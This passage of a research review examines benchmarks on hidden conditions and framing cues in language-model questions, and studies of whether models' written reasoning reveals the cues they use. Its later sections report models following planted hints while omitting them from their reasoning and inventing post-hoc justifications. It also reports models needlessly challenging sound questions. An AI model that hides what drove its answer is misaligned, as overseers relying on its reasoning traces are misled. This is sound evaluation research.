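| Qwen3.5 27B | 3 km | 1 km |
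| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3 32B, for example, would recommend walking to a car wash a kilometre away. It switched to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash than for coffee, so the errand had some influence, but too little to change the answer at short range. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the errand was filling the tank or replacing a flat tyre.

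They argue that GPT-OSS-120B was right for a similar reason. It had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to make it favour driving. This is a reasonable account of its scores, but its answers were still correct. It favoured walking to a nearby coffee shop and driving to a nearby car wash, as a selective model should. The sloping line shows that distance affected how strongly it preferred driving, which doesn't mean it ignored the errand.

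The method also made the model answer before writing any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which suggests that such immediate answers can differ from what a model would advise. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse in Opper's test, where it wrote out its reasoning and was right once in ten tries. The sweeps are good evidence of the models' initial leanings but weaker evidence of their answers after reasoning.

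### From one question to five kinds of hidden condition

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. Its 500 prompts offer a tempting option that is near, quick, cheap or apparently suitable, and most have a hidden condition of one of five kinds:

- *presence*, where something has to be at the destination, such as the car at the car wash
- *capability*, where the method can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa home on foot
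- *validity*, where a precondition fails, such as driving on a flat tyre
- *scope*, where a business doesn't offer the service, such as tyre repair at a petrol station
- *procedure*, where a step or time limit gets in the way, such as a shop being closed

Fourteen models averaged 84.2% accuracy on the 142 basic questions with a hidden condition. They averaged 61.5% on the presence questions and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other kinds. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest misleading cue, such as a very short distance, to 84.3% with the weakest.

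The benchmark also includes 141 rewrites without the hidden condition, and eleven of the models did worse on these than on the originals. This suggested over-application, but the rewrites differed too much from the originals to prove it. One replaced a car wash before a road trip with collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday, which changes much more than the need for the car. Paired versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only four of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met the standard they later adopted for a close match.

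### Building closer pairs

The second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios in which the paired versions differ as little as possible. In one, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the hidden condition that the item is too heavy to carry. The median pair differs by two words or punctuation marks, and no pair differs in length by more than two words.

Each scenario also has two longer versions. One states the condition, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. The other adds an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as the colour of the couch's cover. If the first version helps a model more than the second, the difference comes from the information rather than the extra words.

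Claude drafted the scenarios, but people decided which to keep. Five trained raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. A scenario passed only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and that action differed between the two. Two other people compared each pair side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers began with 141 candidates and finalized each batch of accepted scenarios before testing any model on it.

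The researchers had planned to reject scenarios that scored below 4 out of 5 for naturalness, but they lowered the minimum to 3 because the stricter one would have eliminated every scenario that passed the other checks. Some of the questions may therefore sound odd, which could affect models' answers as well as people's.

In July 2026 the researchers tested each version seven times on each of ten models. The models had to choose between two labelled actions, so a program could read their answers without a judge. The table lists the models by balanced accuracy.

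| | Trick-only accuracy | Over-application | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.80 | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 | 82.6% |
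| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | 93.3% |

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them, so each model's accuracy on trick questions alone was higher than its balanced accuracy. The gap ranged from 4.3 percentage points for DeepSeek R1 to 11.1 for GPT-5.4 and was statistically significant for every model.

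The ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from first on trick-only accuracy to fourth on balanced accuracy and DeepSeek R1 rising from fifth to second. These changes are less certain than the gaps because only about four points of balanced accuracy separate the top five models, the margins of error for their selectivity overlap, and the planned analysis did not include tests of differences between models. The difference between the top five and Llama 4 Scout, however, is much too large to be chance.

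The comparison with people favours the raters, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the raters' judgments also determined which scenarios to keep. Four of five raters had to agree on each version, so their rate of over-application could not exceed 20%. People who had not helped select the scenarios might well do worse. The finding that nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters is therefore weaker evidence than the models' own error rates.

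### Missing a condition and over-applying one

Misses, unlike the other kind of error, were concentrated in the 16 presence scenarios. When the condition applied, the models chose the right action in 73% of those cases, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of scenario. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. In one scenario, someone asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car. On average, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time, five months after the original question had spread across the internet.

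Over-application rates were more even, ranging from 19% to 28% across the kinds of condition. Models were probably not just repeating the answer to the famous question. If they had learned to say "drive" from the car wash example, they should have over-applied most in the presence scenarios, but the rate there was the lowest of the five.

Stating the condition helped the models that tended to miss it. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with adding an irrelevant detail. These models could use the condition when the prompt stated it, so their misses came from failing to supply it themselves. Wu and colleagues found something similar with impossible tasks. When asked only about the relevant fact, models that had gone along with a task often gave answers that implied it couldn't work.

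*The Model Says Walk* describes only what models answer. A follow-up, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), examines the internal activity of two openly available models. It uses probes, which test whether that activity contains certain information, and patching, which transfers activity from one run to another to see whether the answer changes. It concludes that the models miss conditions because the information isn't passed on to the decision, and over-apply them because they already favor one answer. If this holds for other models, fixing one error may not fix the other.

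The errors also have different consequences. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to the car wash to wash a car makes the whole trip useless. Selectivity counts both errors equally, which suits a test of whether a model detected the condition. A person who wants practical advice might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a condition, to DeepSeek R1, which missed a few but less often applied one where it didn't belong. The better choice depends on how often hidden conditions come up in that person's questions.

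The models had to pick one action, whereas in a chat they could say that walking is fine unless the car needs washing. The scenarios are only in English. The researchers left each model's reasoning at its default setting, so the results don't show whether more reasoning would make a model more selective.

### Whether prompts make models more selective

In three separate prompts, Li and colleagues told four of the models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. None of the prompts described the question as a brainteaser, which would have been a framing cue. The researchers specified all twelve combinations of prompt and model in advance, and only one clearly improved selectivity. The prompt to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.88.

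Some prompts made over-application worse. Listing the necessary conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's trick-only accuracy, but the model chose the unnecessary action about five points more often when the condition was absent. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. The researchers kept it out of the main comparison because it came close to revealing the contrast they were testing. This prompt raised DeepSeek R1's over-application by 31 points and cut its selectivity to about 0.53. A test with only trick questions would not have shown this, because the model's trick-only accuracy hardly changed.

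The same prompt for listing conditions had looked effective on HOB, where a model's score was the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts. GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama's gain came from questions without a hidden condition. Its score on questions with one fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

GPT-5.4's gain is harder to dismiss because the prompt raised its score on both kinds of question, by 10.6 points where the condition applied and by 12.1 where it didn't. Scoring both versions would still have shown an improvement, so some other difference between the two benchmarks must explain why the prompt helped on only one of them.

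The answer format may be part of the reason. HOB allowed free-form replies, but CORE-100 required the model to put its choice on the first line. A model that followed this rule could list the conditions only after answering, unless it could reason beforehand in a thinking mode. Jo had blamed the long prompt's failure on the same problem of answering before listing the conditions. This might also explain why the prompts changed selectivity most, for better and for worse, in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it replies. The researchers did not test this explanation and used only one wording of each prompt, so their results don't rule out that Jo's STAR prompt makes models more selective when they can reason first.

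### A judge that applied the condition everywhere

Researchers often use another language model to grade free-form answers, and they may tell it what each question is testing. Li and colleagues tested whether this is reliable for matched pairs. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses whose choices they already knew. In one round, the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, and all 480 verdicts were right.

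In the other round, the judge also saw a description of the hidden condition, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle. This description was the same for every version of a scenario, even the one without the condition. The judge correctly graded all 360 responses to the versions with the condition, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct responses to the versions without it as wrong.

An evaluation that relied on this judge would have reported that the models over-applied conditions almost every time, though they did so in only 24 of the 120 responses. The judge was wrong because it enforced a condition that the question no longer contained.

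HOB's own judge had better information, including notes that the condition no longer applied in the rewritten questions, but it was still less reliable on them. Two people regraded a sample of its verdicts. One agreed with it on 87% of the rewritten questions and the other on 75%, compared with at least 89% for the other kinds of question. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring over-application from a model's explicit choice, or giving the judge separate grading instructions for each version of a question.

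## What the wording of a question implies

Li and colleagues' judge marked correct answers wrong because of a note to expect a hidden condition. A question's wording can create a similar expectation in the model that answers it. The wording may suggest that the question is a trick, that it has an answer, that every detail matters, that the answer lies in a certain direction or that the question comes from an exam. Researchers can study these implications by changing the wording but not the underlying problem. They have tested some of these implications much better than others.

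### "This is a trick"

A forum user asked GPT-5.2, with thinking on, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and it answered "walk". When the user put "Try this brainteaser" before the same question, it answered "drive". The user reported only one answer to each version, so the difference may be due to chance. In chorrocks's later test, GPT-5.2 with thinking on got the unlabelled question right. The label also differs from the structured prompts Jo tried on the car wash question, which specified how the model should work but not what kind of question it was answering.

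Andrew Mayne recommends similar warnings in *Mini Prompts for Trick Questions and Nonsense Inputs*. His example is "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", which a model may answer in earnest. In one prompt, he tells the model that this is a test in which some questions make no sense, and that it should decide whether each one does before answering. This prompt combines two cues, the mention of a test and the warning about nonsense. Mayne writes that he often saw such prompts work, but he gives no figures and doesn't count how often the model rejected sensible questions.

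The evidence that a puzzle label changes answers to text questions is anecdotal. A controlled experiment would use matched pairs of questions, such as one about going to the car wash to wash a car and one about going there to buy a gift card. It would present each question as a riddle, a brainteaser, a test item and a sincere request. Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Fascendini and colleagues called every item a "word problem", so their results concern a riddle's form, not its label. Ullman's test of illusions varied the label and included ordinary items, but used only ten images. Wu and colleagues report that prompts alone closed much of the gap on their impossible tasks, but they included no possible tasks, so they could not count false alarms.

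Better evidence on warnings comes from questions with false premises, such as "In what year did Anne Frank give birth to Goethe?" *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared several ways of making a model check the premise. It tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models on four benchmarks that contain both false-premise questions and sound ones. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also led the model to reject more sound questions.

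The table shows Gemini's results on questions about cancer when it had no reference material. A correction counts if the grader gave it 4 or 5 out of 5, and a challenge to a sound question counts if it dominated the reply or replaced a normal answer. Selectivity is the difference between the correction rate and the challenge rate.

| Instructions | Corrected a false premise | Challenged a sound question | Selectivity |
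|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 29% | 0% | 0.29 |
| Look for errors first, then answer | 54% | 27% | 0.27 |
| Decide separately whether an assumption is false | 92% | 95% | −0.03 |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions | 97% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 3% | 0.47 |

Telling Gemini to look for errors raised corrections by 25 points and needless challenges by 27. The instruction made Gemini more likely to challenge any question, but no better at identifying which ones contained errors.

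The benchmark had only 100 questions of each kind, and they were not matched pairs, so small differences in selectivity mean little. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers. The researchers compared its grades with human grades on the other three benchmarks but not on this one, which requires medical expertise.

### Why a warning may only move the default

A model's decision to treat a question as a trick can depend on two things: how common tricks are, and how well the details of this question fit a trick. In terms of odds,

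odds of a trick after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier those details are in a trick question than in an ordinary one.

Suppose one question in ten is a trick, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a question's details are three times as likely to appear in a trick question as in an ordinary one. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and the best guess is that the question is ordinary. If a warning suggests that half the questions are tricks, the same details give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and the best guess is that the question is a trick. This guess changes for every question with evidence of that strength, including the ordinary ones. Accuracy on trick questions rises, but only because the default answer has changed.

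A warning can do more than this if it makes the model look for better evidence, for example by checking whether the errand requires the car. That works only if the model can carry out the check. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini the premises of the cancer questions one at a time and asked whether each was true. It rejected 93% of the false premises but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With reasoning switched on, those figures were 98% and 22%. A model that accepts so few true premises will raise many false alarms when it is prompted to act on those judgments.

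Whether the instruction helps overall also depends on how often real questions contain false premises. The researchers classified 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13%. On their five-point scale, Gemini averaged 2.19 on false-premise cancer questions and 5.00 on sound ones when simply told to answer. With the instruction to look for errors, it averaged 3.16 and 3.90. Weighting the two kinds of question at 13% and 87% gives an overall average of 4.63 without the instruction and 3.80 with it. The researchers acknowledge that patients may have more misconceptions than the average user, but the instruction would raise the overall average only if more than about 53% of questions had false premises.

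The last row of the table is an exception. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote that prompt, keeping the versions that scored well on both false-premise and sound questions. Corrections rose to 50% and needless challenges only to 3%. The weighted score was 4.65, about the same as with no warning. When the same procedure tuned the prompt on false-premise questions alone, the result made Gemini challenge three quarters of the sound ones. Some instructions can therefore improve selectivity, but a developer has to include sound questions in the tuning to find them.

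### "This can be answered"

People almost always include the information needed to solve a problem when they pose it, and Don relied on this to find the volume of the napkin ring. The same assumption misleads a model when the information is missing.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built the Missing-Premise Benchmark from ordinary problems by removing or altering one necessary condition. In one original, a contest has ten problems, a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every problem and scores 29. If c is the number she got right, then 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so c = 7. The altered version says only that correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them. If a correct answer earns a points and a wrong one loses b, then

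c = (29 + 10b)/(a + b),

and the problem has no single answer. In the researchers' example of a bad reply, the model invents the point values and gives a number.

The benchmark has 274 such items. A reply scores 0 for inventing the missing information without saying so, 25 for stating an assumption, 50 for declining to answer, 75 for giving a formula like the one above and 100 for asking for what is missing. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested, at 20.07, and the others scored between about 4 and 12. Most replies must therefore have given a definite answer, whether or not they stated the assumption behind it.

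Some items make the implication explicit. One asks for the ratio of black to white tiles without saying how many tiles there are, and adds that the answer should be a number. The researchers did not test such items with and without that sentence, so its effect is unknown. Other items can be read charitably. One defines a function for whole numbers below 10 and asks for its value at 11, but a reader might reasonably extend the definition. The score also includes only problems with something missing, so a model that always asked for more information would get 100.

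Training can strengthen the assumption that every question has an answer. When Tong and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models by rewarding only correct answers to solvable problems, the models' benchmark scores fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and from 29.2 to 5.3. A Llama model's score rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2. This difference isn't surprising, because only the Qwen models had first been trained on the researchers' missing-premise data and so had something to unlearn.

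The researchers also trained a model to ask, give a formula or decline, and varied the share of training problems with a missing premise. The results look much like a moving default:

| Training problems with a missing premise | Missing-premise score | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

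Training models on a larger share of unsolvable problems made them better at handling such problems but less accurate on solvable ones. The loss in accuracy was small when up to 30% of the training problems were unsolvable and much larger at 50%. Some of this loss may reflect less training on solvable problems.

Calling a chess position "mate in one" implies that a single move gives checkmate. The journalist Kelsey Piper used to show models a complicated position with that description when no such move existed. *Question the Premise* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high was the first model to pass, in April 2025, after about seven minutes of reasoning. This is an anecdote about one kind of test. Without a similar position that does contain a mate, the test can't distinguish a model that checks the board from one that tends to deny the claim.

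The writer of a problem can cancel the implication that it is solvable by adding a notice that it may have no solution. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested such a notice in *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 155 mathematics problems and versions altered to contain a trap. For example, one original problem is to solve x² + x = 3, and its altered version is to find the *integer* solution, which doesn't exist. A model got credit for an altered problem only if it identified the trap. The table shows accuracy without and with the notice for four of the models.

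| Model | Original problems | Trap problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.5% → 65.8% | 19.0% → 40.7% |
| GPT-4 | 70.3% → 72.1% | 35.5% → 50.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.7% → 61.7% | 7.7% → 26.5% |
| Kimi | 46.1% → 41.4% | 19.6% → 37.1% |

With the warning, all four models caught many more traps here, and only Kimi and Claude lost any accuracy on the originals, so the warning did more than change the models' default response. This is probably because a model can check these traps by doing the mathematics. Solving x² + x = 3 gives (−1 ± √13)/2, which is not an integer, whereas a premise about cancer may be impossible to verify from the question. The models are from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

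People needed the warning less than the models did. Of the students who tried a trap problem without being warned, 83.8% spotted the trap. Zhao and colleagues then warned those who had missed it and let them try again. This raised the share who spotted it to 95.1%, though the second attempt alone may have helped.

### "Every detail matters"

A red herring relies on the assumption that every detail in a question is relevant. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) measured how much red herrings hurt models' performance on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had four versions, with or without an irrelevant passage and with or without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." The passage typically added 37 words to a problem of about 226. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times, producing about 45,000 scored answers.

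Akimitsu has kept the problems private so that models can't train on them. An invented problem of the same kind asks for a monopolist's most profitable price and mentions that the firm pays a fixed rent. The rent doesn't affect that price as long as the firm stays in business, but a careless solver might spread it over the units sold and set the price too high.

| | Without red herring | With red herring | Difference |
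|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% | −11.6 points |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% | −13.1 points |

The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points overall, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation improved accuracy by about six points but did not narrow the gap, which suggests that writing out the steps did not help models discard the irrelevant passage. The final answer followed from the written reasoning in about 85% of replies whether or not the problem contained a red herring, so a reader checking only for consistency would have missed most of the errors the red herring caused.

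Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points in models that reason by default and 13.9 points in those with no reasoning mode, a difference that could be chance. But the reasoning models started at 66.5% and the others at 44.3%, so the reasoning models did better in relative terms, losing about a sixth of their correct answers while the others lost nearly a third. The groups also differ in many ways besides reasoning, and the experiment didn't test the same model with reasoning on and off.

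The experiment was designed so that this cue could only do harm. In most exam questions the details matter, so assuming that they do is useful. The experiment also doesn't show that models made this assumption. The added text might have distracted them in some other way or made the problem harder to follow. Testing models with an equally long but obviously irrelevant passage would help separate these explanations, as would telling them that some of the information might be unnecessary.

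### "The answer lies in this direction"

Asking whether someone spent *more* can suggest that they did. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested this with 300 small arithmetic problems that compare two people's time, money or actions. The model must say whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. Fourteen versions of the prompt vary the wording and its position. Some are neutral, some ask a direct question such as "Did Person A spend more", and others add a hint, such as a remark that Person A often spends more.

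The researchers measured how often a model drifts towards an answer when that answer is wrong:

drift towards "more" = wrong answers of "more" / problems where "more" is wrong.

"More" was the correct answer to 87 of the 300 problems. On the other 213, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly answered "more" 26% of the time even with neutral wording, and the small Qwen2.5 3B did so 93% of the time. Qwen therefore answered "more" to almost every problem, even when the wording didn't favor that answer.

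The cue word "more" increased wrong answers of "more" for most of the six models, and "less" increased wrong answers of "less". The effect of "equal" was the clearest, because models rarely gave that answer wrongly under neutral wording, but some did so up to 94% of the time with the cue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest models in the study, were less affected by "more" than the smaller models but were still sensitive to "equal".

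The models seem to have repeated a word from the prompt rather than inferred what the speaker meant. If the published examples are typical, the hint is about Person A, while the answer describes Person B relative to A. A hint that Person A often spends more should then favour "less", but the models moved towards "more".

These figures come from one-word answers, so the models could not write out the arithmetic. Letting them reason freely before answering reduced the drift, although requiring the reasoning in a fixed data format sometimes preserved it or brought it back. The measure also counts only the drift's harm to accuracy. When the cue word is the right answer, the drift should raise a model's accuracy, so a test whose wording usually points to the correct answer would overstate the model's ability to compare quantities.

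### "This is an exam"

In an informal test in 2025, GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" with a probability close to 100% to the question "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December? Answer with a single word." It also answered that mammoths were still alive in December. Changing the month or replacing Obama with George Washington gave the same result. GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made similar mistakes.

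A person would normally take "December" to mean the most recent one, but the models seem to have interpreted it as whichever December suited the subject. This would make sense in a history quiz, where the topic usually makes the period clear. Requiring a one-word answer may make the question seem more like a quiz, and it rules out a clarifying question about the year.

One variation supports the idea that models fill in a missing date. Asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 said "yes" with near certainty, but for 12 December the probability of "yes" was about 20%. The seventh is the anniversary of the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, so the date may have suggested the year. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, however, gave about 50% for both dates and much less for 4 December.

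None of this shows that an exam-like style causes the mistake. The test had no version in which someone asked the same thing casually or said it was for a quiz, and few of the results were systematic. The models might associate Obama with being president, whatever the style of the question. Filling in a date could also help a user who had left one out by accident. But if the answer is a single word with no year, the user can't see that the model has answered a different question. When GPT-4.1 could use a whole sentence to describe the status of Black people in Alabama in June, it usually made clear that it was talking about the past.

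## What models' written reasoning reveals about the cues they use

A full sentence can show how a model understood a question when a one-word answer does not. Reasoning models write far more than a sentence before they answer, and this text, called a reasoning trace, might show directly whether a model worked out its answer or relied on a cue.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals about the cues it used depends on whether that reasoning helps produce the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes. In one, the prompt shapes the written reasoning, which then determines the answer. In the other, the prompt affects the answer directly, and the reasoning may look plausible without having produced it. A framing cue could affect the answer by either route. On a chemistry question, for example, a model might write that one option is the odd one out and choose it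 for that reason, or it might choose the option for the same reason but write a chemical explanation that never mentions it.

### What models write when they can't see the question

A model that sees only the answer options must choose without the question, so its written reasoning should be a good place to look for the cues it uses. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tested twelve models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. The models answered with and without the question, and with and without reasoning first. They included reasoning models, such as GPT-5, and ordinary models that the researchers prompted to reason, such as DeepSeek V3.

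Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark pairs when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden. Without the question, every model still beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. When they answered immediately, three of the weaker or smaller models scored almost as well on SuperGPQA without the question as with it. Reasoning widened that gap, so on hard questions it may have helped these models use the question instead of the options alone.

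Much longer reasoning barely raised accuracy when the models saw only the answer choices, so the researchers suggest that the models solve these items in much the same way however long they reason. But longer reasoning also didn't significantly improve accuracy when the models could see the question, so this result is only weak evidence about guessing in particular.

To find out how the models guessed, one researcher read 180 traces for ARC items, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. A colleague independently labelled 20 of them and agreed 93% of the time. They found five strategies:

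- recalling facts, such as that living things need energy to survive
- eliminating options that are false, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass
- noticing patterns, such as that three of the options are non-renewable resources
- guessing the hidden question and answering it
- using a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

### Whether some ways of guessing are less of a problem

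The researchers argue that only the shallow cues are clearly a flaw. The other strategies rely on knowledge or skills the examiner wanted to test, or on more demanding ones, and students with partial knowledge guess in similar ways. On this view, a model's high score when it sees only the answer choices doesn't by itself show that the benchmark is faulty or that the model is cheating.

Their results give this view some support. On ARC, using a shallow cue roughly halved the odds of a correct answer, after allowing for differences between the models. But on MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure. When a model guessed the hidden question on ARC, its guess had the same meaning as the real question in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly.

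That difference suggests that reconstructing the question led the models to the right answer, but the reverse is also possible. A model that already favours the right option will tend to write a question that fits it, and such a question is more likely to match the real one. The model writes the question before the answer, but this doesn't show which came first in its internal processing.

Whether recalling facts is harmless also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A model that picks the only true statement has shown some knowledge of science, but it may not be able to tell which of four true statements answers a particular question.

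The same models' traces were more reassuring when the question was visible. The models still recalled facts and eliminated options, but any shallow remarks usually came after they had solved the problem. For example, one model remarked that some of the speeds offered for a turtle were implausibly fast.

These findings assume that the traces describe what the models did, which the researchers checked in three ways. Models usually gave the same answer with reasoning as without it. In more than 90% of cases, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen. When the researchers tampered with the options of 42 items, for instance by replacing one with "banana", the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

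The first two checks are weak evidence, because a model that chose an answer immediately and then wrote a justification would pass both. The third is stronger, but a banana among scientific aims is hard to overlook, so mentioning it doesn't show that the model would mention a subtler cue. The researchers therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence" of how a model could have succeeded.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the trace

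A stronger check is to add a cue that changes the model's answer, then see whether the trace mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025) did this with MMLU questions in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They asked each question first without a cue and then with one, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the option the cue indicated. They then used another model to check each trace for an acknowledgment that the cue had influenced the answer. Repeating the cue was not enough.

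DeepSeek R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Other cues produced lower rates, as the table shows.

| Cue | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ 32B Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
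| A black square marking one option | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The prompt begins with easy questions in which a black square marks each correct answer, and the final question has a square beside an option that may be wrong. The square works much like a cue in the format of a test. In three quarters of the cases where R1 switched to the marked option, its written reasoning didn't give the square as the reason.

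The measured rates at which models mention the cues may be slightly too low. Models also switch answers by chance or because of small changes in the prompt, about 1% to 5% of the time, and in those cases there is no influence from the cue to mention. The cues caused reasoning models to switch about 10% to 30% of the time, so these other switches can explain only some of the cases where the written reasoning doesn't mention the cue.

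This method works because the cue usually leads the model to a wrong answer. But most framing cues in real tests point to the right answer. If a model would have answered correctly anyway, such a cue doesn't change its answer, so the experiment can't measure how often traces leave out helpful cues.

A model may also be more likely to write down a cue when using it takes some work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models on questions each could already answer, comparing hints that state the answer in a hidden tag with hints that require a calculation to find it. Written reasoning remained informative when the model had to compute something to use the hint. Choosing the longest option or expecting a trick takes no such computation, so models can more easily use these cues without mentioning them.

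### Asking models to report hints

If models leave cues out of their written reasoning, an evaluator could tell them to mention any they notice. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this on eleven models with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. When asked only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Among models with full samples, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference, but telling them to check for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%.

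But the same instruction led models to report a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none. Models seem to have over-applied the instruction, which a test with a hint in every question would have missed. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models follow the misleading hints 23.7 points more often.

The false reports may be less common than they appear. Mehta detected them by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "observe". Unless the search accounted for negation, a reply such as "I noticed no hints" would count as reporting a hint. Such replies are likely because the models were told to state what they observed. The same problem could inflate the perfect score on questions with hints.

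Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes more than 98% of the time. He concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the follow-up question itself suggests that there was a hint, and the model could reread the original question before replying, so a "yes" doesn't show that the hint affected the first answer. The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it doesn't show how often models conceal an influence and isn't comparable with Chua and Evans's rates.

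### Different arguments for the same answer

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar problem in questions without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare the same two things in opposite orders, so the correct answer to one is "yes" and to the other "no".

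One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and answered "no" again. The correct answer was "yes", because of the same difference in hemispheres. The model gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

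Each argument looks reasonable by itself and contains no mention of a preference for "no", so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. In other pairs, models changed the facts instead, for example by giving the same film different release dates.

The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points. And the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that leaning. By this standard, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. A much larger thinking budget raised Claude's rate slightly, because the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer when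 it had previously declined to answer.

Reversing a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and the answer may then follow honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues can't rule this out, but they could partly detect a model's leaning from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. This fits better with the model reaching an answer first and justifying it afterward.

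### Training that removes the evidence

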